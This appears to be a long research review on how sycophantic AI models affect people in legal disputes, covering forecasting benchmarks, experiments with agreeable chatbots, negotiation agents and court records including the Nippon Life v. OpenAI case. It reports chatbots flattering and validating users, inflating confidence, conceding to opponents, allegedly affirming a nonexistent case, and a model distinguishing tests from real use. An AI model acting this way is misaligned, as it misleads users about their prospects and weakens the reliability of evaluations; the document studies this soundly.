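Even an assistant that isn't sycophantic can give an inflated forecast, because the forecast depends heavily on which arguments the assistant is given. Legal Futures reports on experiments in which AI models acted as judges. Across 20 systems, the side with the stronger AI advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most uneven contests. Those judges received arguments from both sides, whereas an assistant given only the engineer's account will overestimate his chances unless it allows for what the company might say.

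The assistant would give the same forecast to a neutral stranger who pasted in the engineer's account, so the forecast would not count as sycophancy caused by the engineer's role. It would still move the two sides' expectations apart if the company consulted an assistant and gave it only the company's account. A test will miss this effect if it gives both sides the same complete file, and will measure it together with sycophancy if it gives each side only its own account.

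Users may also paste in legal passages that are wrong or do not apply. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that larger models were worse than smaller ones at resisting misleading legal authority. With such material in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored 13.4%, while the much smaller Qwen-3 8B scored 20.3%. These models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference. An engineer who copies a favourable but mistaken rule from a website may get an answer based on it.

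### Forecasts and confidence

Forecasting tests usually give a model a neutral description of the case, so they show how accurate an assistant could be without a client to please. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimated the probability that the court had found a violation. The court had found one in half of the cases. Across pairs of one case with a violation and one without, GPT-5.5 gave the higher probability to the case with the violation 85% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 83% of the time. A simple statistical program that was trained on 9,000 earlier cases and looked only at which words appeared did about as well, at 84%.

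The models' probabilities were less reliable than their rankings. Stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 16 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 for GPT-5.5. Saka, who works for a legal-AI company, describes Claude as mildly overconfident. The balanced sample may have contributed, since the court finds a violation in about 90% of cases in the full dataset, and a model that expected this rate would overestimate violations. These errors are not directly comparable with the 7 points by which the lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study overestimated their chances, because overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out in Saka's measure.

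Forecasting a real dispute is harder than Saka's test, because Saka's facts came from the judgments, after the court had already sorted out what happened. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using only what was on the record at each stage of 102,721 US civil cases. Its statistical model, which is not a chat assistant, predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it gave a probability that high for only about one document in twenty. New filings did not generally make its forecasts more certain.

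An assistant that confidently predicts victory after reading one party's account is therefore probably claiming too much. The comparison is rough because Lera and colleagues count settlement as a separate outcome, which lowers the probability of a win, so a plaintiff's chance of winning if the case goes to trial could be higher. But most cases remained uncertain even with a model that had the court filings and the results of similar cases.

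Overconfidence also appears outside law. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Every model was overconfident, with average errors ranging from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to almost 40 for a version of GPT-5.2 that reasoned at length before answering. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than giving every question the same 40% probability.

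Overconfidence alone does not necessarily prevent a settlement. If an assistant wrongly told both the engineer and the company that he had a 75% chance of winning, he would accept anything above $60,000 and the company would pay up to $90,000. They could settle easily, though for too much money. Bargaining fails when the error depends on who is asking, and neutral forecasting tests cannot detect this dependence.

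### Sycophancy scores for newer models

Developers now report on sycophancy in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Test scores in general call for caution because, according to the card, the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour.

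A discouraging assistant could make a settlement worse for its user, though it would not block one. If it lowered the engineer's estimate of his chances from 60% to 50%, he would accept as little as $35,000. Splitting the settlement range evenly would then bring him $45,000, $5,000 less than before. A developer that reduces sycophancy too crudely could therefore cause users to lose money through poor settlements instead of failed negotiations.

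Among the general tests of sycophancy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues review, SYCON Bench measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of the user's self-image. Studies of personal advice come closer to disputes. In one of them, models affirmed users 49% more than people did, according to Fortune (2026). None of these tests or studies measures estimates of a legal claim's chances or value.

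The dispute tests offer some evidence of progress. In *DLawBench*, the combined score for getting the facts right and resolving the issues rose from 0.50 for GPT-5.2 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5. Claude's score barely changed, from 0.43 for Opus 4.6 to 0.44 for Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger models, but doing better on general sycophancy tests does not guarantee better advice about a lawsuit.

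### Agents that concede too early

A model that negotiates for its user may hurt the user by agreeing too readily with the other side. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that training on human preferences encourages agents to accept an opponent's framing or concede too soon. They cite earlier studies in which models often accepted offers that were worse than an available alternative, or fell for aggressive bargaining tactics.

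In Albayaydh and Zhao's experiments, agents running on each of two models bargained 30 times under each set of rules. In free conversation, they agreed about 97% of the time with one model and 93% with the other. When they had to use a fixed format for offers and replies, they always agreed. Sensible bargainers also agree when a settlement range exists, so these rates do not show that any agent gave in. Early concessions could also come from poor arithmetic or a habit of splitting the difference because it seems fair.

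Suppose an assistant negotiating for the engineer accepts the company's argument that his chance of winning is only 40%. It would then treat any offer above $25,000 as acceptable, although his own 60% estimate implies a minimum of $45,000. He could prevent this by giving the assistant a fixed minimum, as long as an agreeable assistant has not already inflated that figure.

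## Experiments on what agreeable assistants do to users

An assistant that favours its user can inflate the user's forecast only if the user believes what it says. Researchers have begun to test this by having people talk to an agreeable chatbot and then asking how right they feel, how certain they are or what they choose. The results seem to conflict. In personal quarrels and political discussions, chatbots instructed to agree left people more certain of their own side than chatbots instructed to disagree. But in a wide range of economic decisions, ordinary AI advice made people's choices more moderate and more accurate.

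### Feeling in the right

In a *Science* paper published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For each set, they calculated the share of endorsements among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action.

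The models endorsed users "49% more often" than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because readers had condemned the writer of every Reddit post in the sample, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The models endorsed the writer 51% of the time on the Reddit posts, and the user 47% of the time on the harmful acts. The Reddit figure somewhat overstates the models' bias, because even an impartial judge would disagree with some of the readers' verdicts, and every disagreement would favour the writer. But such a judge would be unlikely to side with half of the writers.

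Three randomised experiments then tested how endorsement affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Readers had blamed the writer in each one, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either an agreeable or a critical chatbot. The agreeable one endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much in the right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

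| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, agreeable v critical | Willingness to repair, agreeable v critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Scenario, with replies attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Live chat about the participant's own conflict | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

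Participants' behaviour changed as well as their ratings. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received agreeable advice. Refusing to apologise can also matter in a lawsuit, because some claimants want an apology as well as money.

The reply's tone and supposed author made no clear difference to its influence. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it affected their judgment just as much when they thought an AI had. An assistant that flatters users in the dry style of a legal memo may therefore influence them as much as a friendly one.

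The effects were smallest in the live chats, which most resemble a real dispute. People know much more about their own conflicts than about an imagined one, so a chatbot's opinion may influence them less. Cheng and colleagues also steered participants towards fairly mild and ambiguous conflicts to avoid distressing them. A dismissal or an injury would involve stronger feelings, which could make people more eager for support or too set in their views for a chatbot to sway.

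Participants also trusted the agreeable version 6% to 9% more than the critical one and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In a dispute that lasts for months, an agreeable assistant may therefore have more chances to influence its user.

### Agreeable, critical or neutral

These experiments compare an agreeable assistant only with a critical one, so they do not show how much the agreeable assistant inflates users' beliefs. In the live chats, participants' self-ratings averaged roughly 5.2 after agreeable advice and 4.2 after critical advice. The agreeable assistant caused the whole difference if participants rated themselves at 4.2 before the chat, but if they started at 5.2, it changed nothing and the critical assistant lowered their ratings.

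Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a chatbot's neutral replies as approval, so neutrality may not be enough to solve the problem. If an assistant drafts the engineer's demand letter without comment, he may assume it thinks he has a case.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, the agreeable version did not increase blame. They also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups discussed personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day. People who used the agreeable one felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not clearly more certain than those who used the neutral one. This could mean that agreement adds little to people's confidence, or that neutral replies also reassure them.

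Participants who used the agreeable chatbot were also more inclined to act on its advice than those who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were more likely to feel that they had discussed their problem enough (an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. If the dismissed supervisor reacts the same way, she may not call her union representative. Without a second opinion, her forecast would stay too high even if the assistant had not raised it.

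### Certainty about politics

Experiments on political opinions provide a better comparison because they included a control group that talked about an unrelated topic. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic Chatbots Inflate People's Perceptions That They Are "Better Than Average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate their views, instructions to question them, or no special instructions. The control group chatted about cats and dogs.

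The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and separated agreement that came with facts from agreement that came without them.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"* that a validating chatbot made users' attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not clearly make attitudes more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

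These effects are small. Certainty about gun control differs from a forecast of a trial, but suppose a similar chat raised the engineer's estimate of his chances by 4 points, from 60% to 64%. He and the company could still settle, because the settlement range does not disappear until his estimate reaches 70%. They could settle even if the company's managers also became 4 points more confident. An effect of this size would cause an impasse only if the effects of repeated chats added up or a party started close to the limit.

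In the third experiment, validation without facts made the chat more enjoyable, but people's views became more extreme mainly because they heard facts that supported only one side. This fits Batista and Griffiths' results with number puzzles. An assistant that finds the engineer four favourable precedents may therefore inflate his forecast more than one that calls him brave for standing up to his employer.

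The validating chatbots also made participants more likely to consider themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect in their three-week study, which used a neutral chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear whether flattery has a lasting effect on how people see themselves. If it does, it could influence disputes over conduct at work, since a person who feels unusually competent may find a poor performance review harder to believe.

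### Advice that moderates decisions

The main evidence against the suspected harm comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people in the United States a selection from 30 standard tasks in economics and psychology. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill or updating a probability after new evidence. Others depended on the participant's own values or on guessing what someone else would do. Most offered real money, typically a bonus of a few dollars.

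Each participant did ten tasks. In each one, they first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger a lot of money or very little. The researchers then randomly gave them either no chat, a chat of about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was meant to resemble products such as ChatGPT. Finally, participants made their decision.

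The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

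These results surprised other researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot in the same tasks, and 82% expected it to push people further apart.

When instructed to build confidence, the chatbot supported the user in 77% of its arguments, and the moderating effect shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit of advice, but it did not leave people further apart than if they had received no advice.

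Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it still mentioned points the user had overlooked. When one participant leaned towards signing up for many counting jobs, the chatbot agreed that this could bring in more money but warned that repetitive work often takes longer than people expect. One objection the user hasn't considered can outweigh several familiar arguments. Participants may also have discounted the chatbot's praise, as informed users do in the Bayesian models. The experiment does not separate these explanations, although the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

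If the same thing happened in a lawsuit, assistants would make settlement easier. Suppose the engineer and the company both consult one, and the gap between their estimates of his chances of winning shrinks by a fifth, from 20 percentage points to 16. Their settlement range would then widen from $10,000 to $14,000.

The effects on confidence are less reassuring. Participants became more certain that they had chosen well after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and more certain still after talking to the more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic chatbot also improved their accuracy less, though this difference was not significant in every analysis. People can become too certain of a forecast without raising it. If the engineer becomes sure that his chance is 60%, he will settle for the same amount as before, but a damaging document from the company may be less likely to change his mind.

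*AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that when participants had no money at stake, 17% declined to answer without AI advice and 1% declined with it. The advice also nearly doubled their reported confidence. When money was at stake, it still raised confidence, but by less. Lawsuits involve many questions that nobody can yet answer, so an assistant could do harm by making its user unwilling to admit they don't know.

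### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the studies compared their agreeable chatbots with different things. The largest effects, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, come from comparing agreeable chatbots with critical ones. When researchers compared using an ordinary chatbot with getting no advice, or with chatting about pets, they found either no clear increase in extremity or a decrease. None of these experiments shows that a typical assistant makes people more extreme than they would have been alone.

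Findings still conflict on chatbots explicitly instructed to support the user. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, such a chatbot made political attitudes more extreme than an irrelevant chat did. But chatbots with these instructions had no significant effect on choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, compared with no chat.

This could be because the user's self-image is more at stake in some topics than in others. Many people see their position on abortion or gun control as part of who they are, and someone in a quarrel wants to believe that they behaved well. Few people care in the same way about what they should pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved. Their ordinary chatbot moderated choices in moral tasks as much as in others, but these tasks did not test the point well, because deciding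 how much money to give a stranger does not require anyone to admit having treated a colleague badly.

Self-image cannot be the whole explanation. In Cheng and colleagues' scenario experiments, participants judged an imaginary person's conduct, so their own reputation was hardly at risk. Yet the agreeable replies had a larger effect there than in the chats about participants' own conflicts. Participants knew only a short description of each scenario, which probably made them easier to persuade.

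The information available to the chatbot also differs. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the opening message described the problem in the same way whichever option the user preferred, so the chatbot could notice what the user had missed. In a personal conflict, the chatbot has only one person's account and cannot know what that person has left out.

A legal forecast like the engineer's depends on both kinds of question. Asking what employees with similar salaries usually recover is much like asking for help with a tax bill, and an assistant may well lower an inflated expectation. Asking whether the company treated him unfairly is more like asking about a quarrel. An assistant could therefore make him more realistic about the size of the award but less realistic about his chance of winning it.

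### Preparing for a negotiation

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) comes closer to bargaining. Mediators often talk to each party privately before a joint session to find out what matters to them and where they might compromise. Bergen and Kraus built a chatbot on GPT-4o to hold these conversations and compared it with professional mediators. Their 38 participants, all students, prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the chatbot for about ten minutes, and the other 18 talked to a human mediator.

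Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of the chatbot's messages, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators'. These are shares of messages, not of disputes in which the chatbot took the user's side. Not every affirmation was sycophantic. When a student did not want to dust or vacuum, the chatbot called this a reasonable preference and suggested offering to do another chore, which is sensible advice for a negotiator.

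Students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. On average, the ratings rose by 0.20 points with the chatbot and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign of entrenchment, because people who care more about every issue have less to trade. But the measure is indirect, since a student might rate quiet hours as more important after realising that exams are close and still be willing to compromise.

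The study does not show that affirmation caused the entrenchment. Bergen and Kraus do not report assigning students to the chatbot or the mediators at random, and the two differed in many ways besides how often they affirmed people. With about 20 students in each group, chance could also account for some of the difference.

Bergen and Kraus then revised the chatbot and tried it on 22 other students. The new instructions were to affirm less, challenge vague answers, ask how the roommates might see things, and question whether the student's hopes were realistic. The chatbot already had a second AI module that checked each message before the student saw it. With stricter criteria, this module rejected 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6%. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human mediators' rate.

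This shows that instructions can change what a chatbot writes, but Bergen and Kraus did not report whether students' positions still hardened. They also changed several instructions at once and did not randomly assign students to the old or new version. Students' confidence in their ability to negotiate rose from 3.68 to 4.41 on a five-point scale, so a less affirming chatbot can still leave people feeling prepared. Nobody in either study then negotiated, so it is unknown whether any of these changes would have affected an agreement.

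### Whether users notice

Users could protect themselves if they could tell when an assistant was giving up accuracy to agree with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one with no special instructions, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on neutral general-knowledge questions, but their final accuracy was very different when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

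| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Clears both sides of the same conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The last column comes from 1,591 conflicts that Naveed and Fain presented once from each person's perspective. An accurate assistant would clear both people in some of these conflicts, because sometimes neither has done anything wrong. The strongly sycophantic version cleared both in more than three times as many conflicts as the version that put accuracy first. In a real dispute, each person would see only the verdict in their own favour.

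Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The version that put accuracy first got the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Ratings for the two sycophantic versions did not differ clearly from those for the ordinary version.

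Participants' approval was therefore a poor guide to how well a version resisted pressure. The experiment did not directly test whether participants notice errors, because they rated discussions of opinions with no correct answer, while accuracy was scored on factual questions. They may also have disliked the most accurate version for its blunter tone rather than its independence. In a second experiment, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ clearly between chatbot versions.

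The most accurate version may have made some people less confident. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of those with the ordinary version, although this result became less certain once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Average changes in confidence did not differ clearly between the versions. A drop in confidence can help overconfident litigants, but they may then rate the assistant poorly and switch to another.

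Other experiments suggest that people mistake agreement for fairness. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw chatbots that validated them as unbiased and those that challenged them as highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described agreeable chatbots as "objective" or "honest", and those who saw the chatbot as more objective were more influenced by it. Someone who consults an assistant because it has no stake in the dispute may therefore be especially easy to mislead.

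Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Participants in other studies preferred agreeable chatbots, but those studies mostly compared them with critical ones. The findings are compatible, because users may dislike criticism without wanting more agreement than ordinary assistants already provide.

Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them from it. For *Warning Labels Shift Perceptions of Sycophantic AI, but Not Its Influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a real dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw one that also described the harm this could do. The warnings changed what participants thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced how right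 they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

### What the experiments leave out

No published experiment seems to have measured how much an agreeable assistant raises a party's estimate of their chance of winning a legal dispute. None seems to have given assistants to two opposed parties with money at stake and recorded both their forecasts and whether they settled. The 1995 timing experiment did this without assistants. The newer experiments each have some of these elements. For example, Conlon and Schwardmann paid people for their decisions but gave them no legal claim to argue over, while Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed real conflicts without the other person taking part.

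Several studies of AI in negotiation come close to testing how sycophantic assistants affect the beliefs of people in a dispute. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three people bargain for payouts with an AI that advised them, commented on their proposed offers or negotiated for them. The players had real opponents and money at stake, but they were trading in a game and had no trial to forecast. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human sellers argued with an AI buyer, sometimes with an AI mediator, and could reach an impasse. Because the buyer was an AI and the mediator was instructed to be neutral, the experiment could not show what happens when each side has its own assistant.

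*Does AI Coaching Prepare Us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared a specialised AI coach, ChatGPT and a printed handbook as ways for 267 people to prepare for a negotiation at work. The specialised coach reduced fear the most, while the handbook made people feel most empowered. Less fear could help an employee who would otherwise accept too little, but it could also encourage one with a weak case to refuse a good offer. The study cannot show which happens more often, because it measured how people felt about negotiating and did not observe them doing it.

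## Reports from courts, lawyers and mediators

Evidence about assistants in real disputes comes from court records, a lawsuit against OpenAI, and complaints from lawyers and mediators. People in these disputes had far more at stake than most participants in the experiments. But nobody recorded their forecasts before and after they consulted an assistant, so this evidence cannot directly show that assistants inflated their beliefs.

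### More plaintiffs without lawyers

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts in the fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and in 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, the share had reached 22.30%. The average number of these cases per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the average for cases brought by lawyers fell slightly, from 31,654 to 30,637.

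The self-represented share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year in the 15 years before the release, and by about 3 points a year afterward. One would expect a gradual acceleration like this if people slowly learned that a chatbot could write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. The increase remained after Cohen-Sasson allowed for the court district, the type of case and the pandemic. But other changes since 2022 could have contributed, and Cohen-Sasson does not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

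The increase also varied by type of case. In civil rights cases, which include many claims of discrimination at work, the self-represented share rose from 28.16% to 35.60%. In a broad category of other claims under federal statutes, it rose from 11.23% to 19.51%. It barely changed in labour and intellectual property cases, and it fell in immigration and Social Security cases.

### Complaints that resemble AI writing

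Court records do not show who used an assistant, so Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI use in 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, drawn from the two categories with the largest increases. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on three features that are more common in AI-generated text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The method flags a complaint if its average rank is above the 75th percentile. For example, it would flag a complaint at the 80th percentile for similar sentence length, the 85th for chatbot words and the 70th for vocabulary, because the average is 78.

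Some complaints from before ChatGPT also pass the threshold, since some people write this way without help. Cohen-Sasson therefore subtracted the earlier share of flagged complaints from the later one. The difference was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for chatbot prose. The share of flagged complaints also rose along with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings.

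The flag measures a trend more reliably than it identifies individual users. It will miss a plaintiff who asks a chatbot about the chances of winning and then writes the complaint alone. Such plaintiffs matter here because flattery about the strength of a claim may leave no trace in the complaint.

Visible AI writing also seems too rare to explain all of the growth in lawsuits. About 35% of the later self-represented cases were above the earlier quarterly average, but the extra flagged complaints made up only about 10% of the complaints Cohen-Sasson read. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different mixes of cases. Either many people used AI in less visible ways, or something else also led more people to sue without a lawyer.

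Flagged complaints did worse in court, although they looked more professional in their use of legal citations. Among freely written complaints, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others.

| Outcome of cases that had ended | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| The case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
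| The plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment, and the plaintiffs won three of them, so the difference in win rates could easily be due to chance. The data therefore do not show that AI-style drafting either raises or lowers a plaintiff's chance of winning.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in dismissals, but timing may explain part of it. Flagged complaints became more common over the period, so they are newer on average. Many of the newest cases are still open, and those that have ended did so quickly, often because a judge dismissed them. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that the results could change once the remaining cases end.

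Little can be learned about settlement from these figures either, because Cohen-Sasson's definition of a dismissal excludes settlements and cases that plaintiffs withdrew. The other 38.9% of flagged cases and 46.4% of unflagged cases ended in a settlement, a withdrawal or a judgment, but Cohen-Sasson does not report how many ended in each way. Plaintiffs who used AI may have settled less often, but some of their lawsuits may have led to settlements that would not have happened without AI, as when a company pays a plaintiff with a weak case to avoid the cost of a trial.

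### Three explanations for the dismissals

Cohen-Sasson suggests assistants may make a complaint look better without improving its substance. A federal judge first asks whether the facts in the complaint make the claim plausible. A chatbot can easily add citations and formal language, but it is less reliable at giving a specific account of the plaintiff's circumstances.

Cheaper drafting may also lead people to file doubtful claims that they would once have given up on. The average case would then be weaker even if assistants wrote every complaint well.

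The remaining explanation is sycophancy. An assistant that accepts the user's view of events may convince someone without legal training that a weak claim is strong. Cohen-Sasson suggests this may add to the effect of cheaper drafting, since an assistant could make a lawsuit seem justified as well as easy.

Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using court records. Suppose two people each have a 5% chance of winning $100,000, and suing would cost each of them $15,000. Neither has a financial reason to sue. The first person's assistant cuts the cost to $3,000, which makes suing worthwhile even with a 5% chance of winning. The second person's assistant leaves the cost unchanged but convinces its user that the chance is 20%. Both people sue, both complaints read as if a chatbot wrote them, and a judge probably dismisses both. The records would look the same, although only the second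 person has an inflated belief.

Cohen-Sasson could not distinguish the two without knowing what each plaintiff believed and what the assistant had told them. The study also lacks an independent rating of each claim's merits, so it cannot show whether a claim was weak or was strong but badly presented by a chatbot.

People who had not appeared in the sample before filed 79.4% of flagged complaints and 70.2% of unflagged ones, so it is unlikely that a few habitual litigants account for the pattern. Newcomers may be especially easy to mislead because they have no experience of court to help them judge an assistant's encouragement. But they also have the most to gain from help with drafting, which could also explain their larger share.

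### The Dela Torre case

The dispute over Graciela Dela Torre's settlement shows one user in more detail, although most of the account comes from her opponent, the insurer Nippon Life. According to its complaint against OpenAI (Nippon Life, 2026), she received disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow until the insurer stopped them in November 2021. She sued over this and settled. A year after the settlement, she wrote to her lawyer that it might have left out important facts. He replied that nothing was missing and reminded her of the release she had signed.

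Nippon alleges that when she asked ChatGPT whether this letter was gaslighting, it answered that the letter invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and tried to manipulate her emotionally. Nippon says that these conversations led her to fire her lawyers, and that ChatGPT then suggested grounds for reopening the case, including that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only after signing.

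She filed the motion herself on 22 January 2025, and the court denied it three weeks later, holding that the settlement was valid and that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The court's findings concern the settlement and do not establish what ChatGPT told her.

Nippon counts 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the same case. Dela Torre also began a second lawsuit against two other companies and added Nippon to it in March 2025. Nippon counts 44 motions, petitions and similar requests in that lawsuit. The filings are on the court record, and Dela Torre has told the court that she regards ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers. But Nippon's claim that ChatGPT drafted all the filings rests partly on their style and formatting. Nippon also points out that one filing cites a case that, according to Nippon, does not exist.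 When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT replied that it was familiar with it.

Even if every allegation is true, the case is weak evidence of belief inflation. Dela Torre already wanted to reopen the settlement when she wrote to her lawyer, before the alleged exchange with ChatGPT about his reply. ChatGPT may have strengthened that wish, and she may have lost the one adviser who was telling her to stop because of it, but it did not create her dissatisfaction. Nippon argues that her filings came from anger and a desire for revenge rather than a misunderstanding of the law. If so, she might have continued even with a realistic forecast. But Nippon has a reason to stress her anger, because its claim for abuse of process depends on an improper motive.

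Dela Torre tried to undo an agreement the parties had already reached, which also distinguishes the case from a failed negotiation. If attempts like hers became common, they could make settlements harder to reach. For example, if the company in the engineer's case expected to spend $5,000 on lawyers to answer motions to reopen a settlement, the most it would pay him would fall from $55,000 to $50,000, and the settlement range would be half as wide.

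In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Nippon's lawsuit. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person, has no legal skill and does not practise law. OpenAI also argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. It adds that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

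Kalish writes that the parties also disagree about intent. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, shown by how it trained the model. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

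The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. A ruling on OpenAI's motion would not establish what ChatGPT said, because a court at this stage generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a claim. Nippon's claims of contract interference, unlicensed legal practice and abuse of process also do not require it to prove sycophancy, since a non-sycophantic assistant could have drafted the same motions. If the lawsuit continues, the chat records may become evidence and could confirm what ChatGPT said about the letter. But only a test like the one Stanford Law School proposed, which varies the answer the user seems to want, could show whether her wishes influenced what it said.

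### What lawyers and mediators report

Lawyers describe similar trouble in ordinary negotiations. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say clients' use of AI has made cases harder to resolve. They describe clients who expect too much from their claims, bring in inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and question their lawyers' advice more often.

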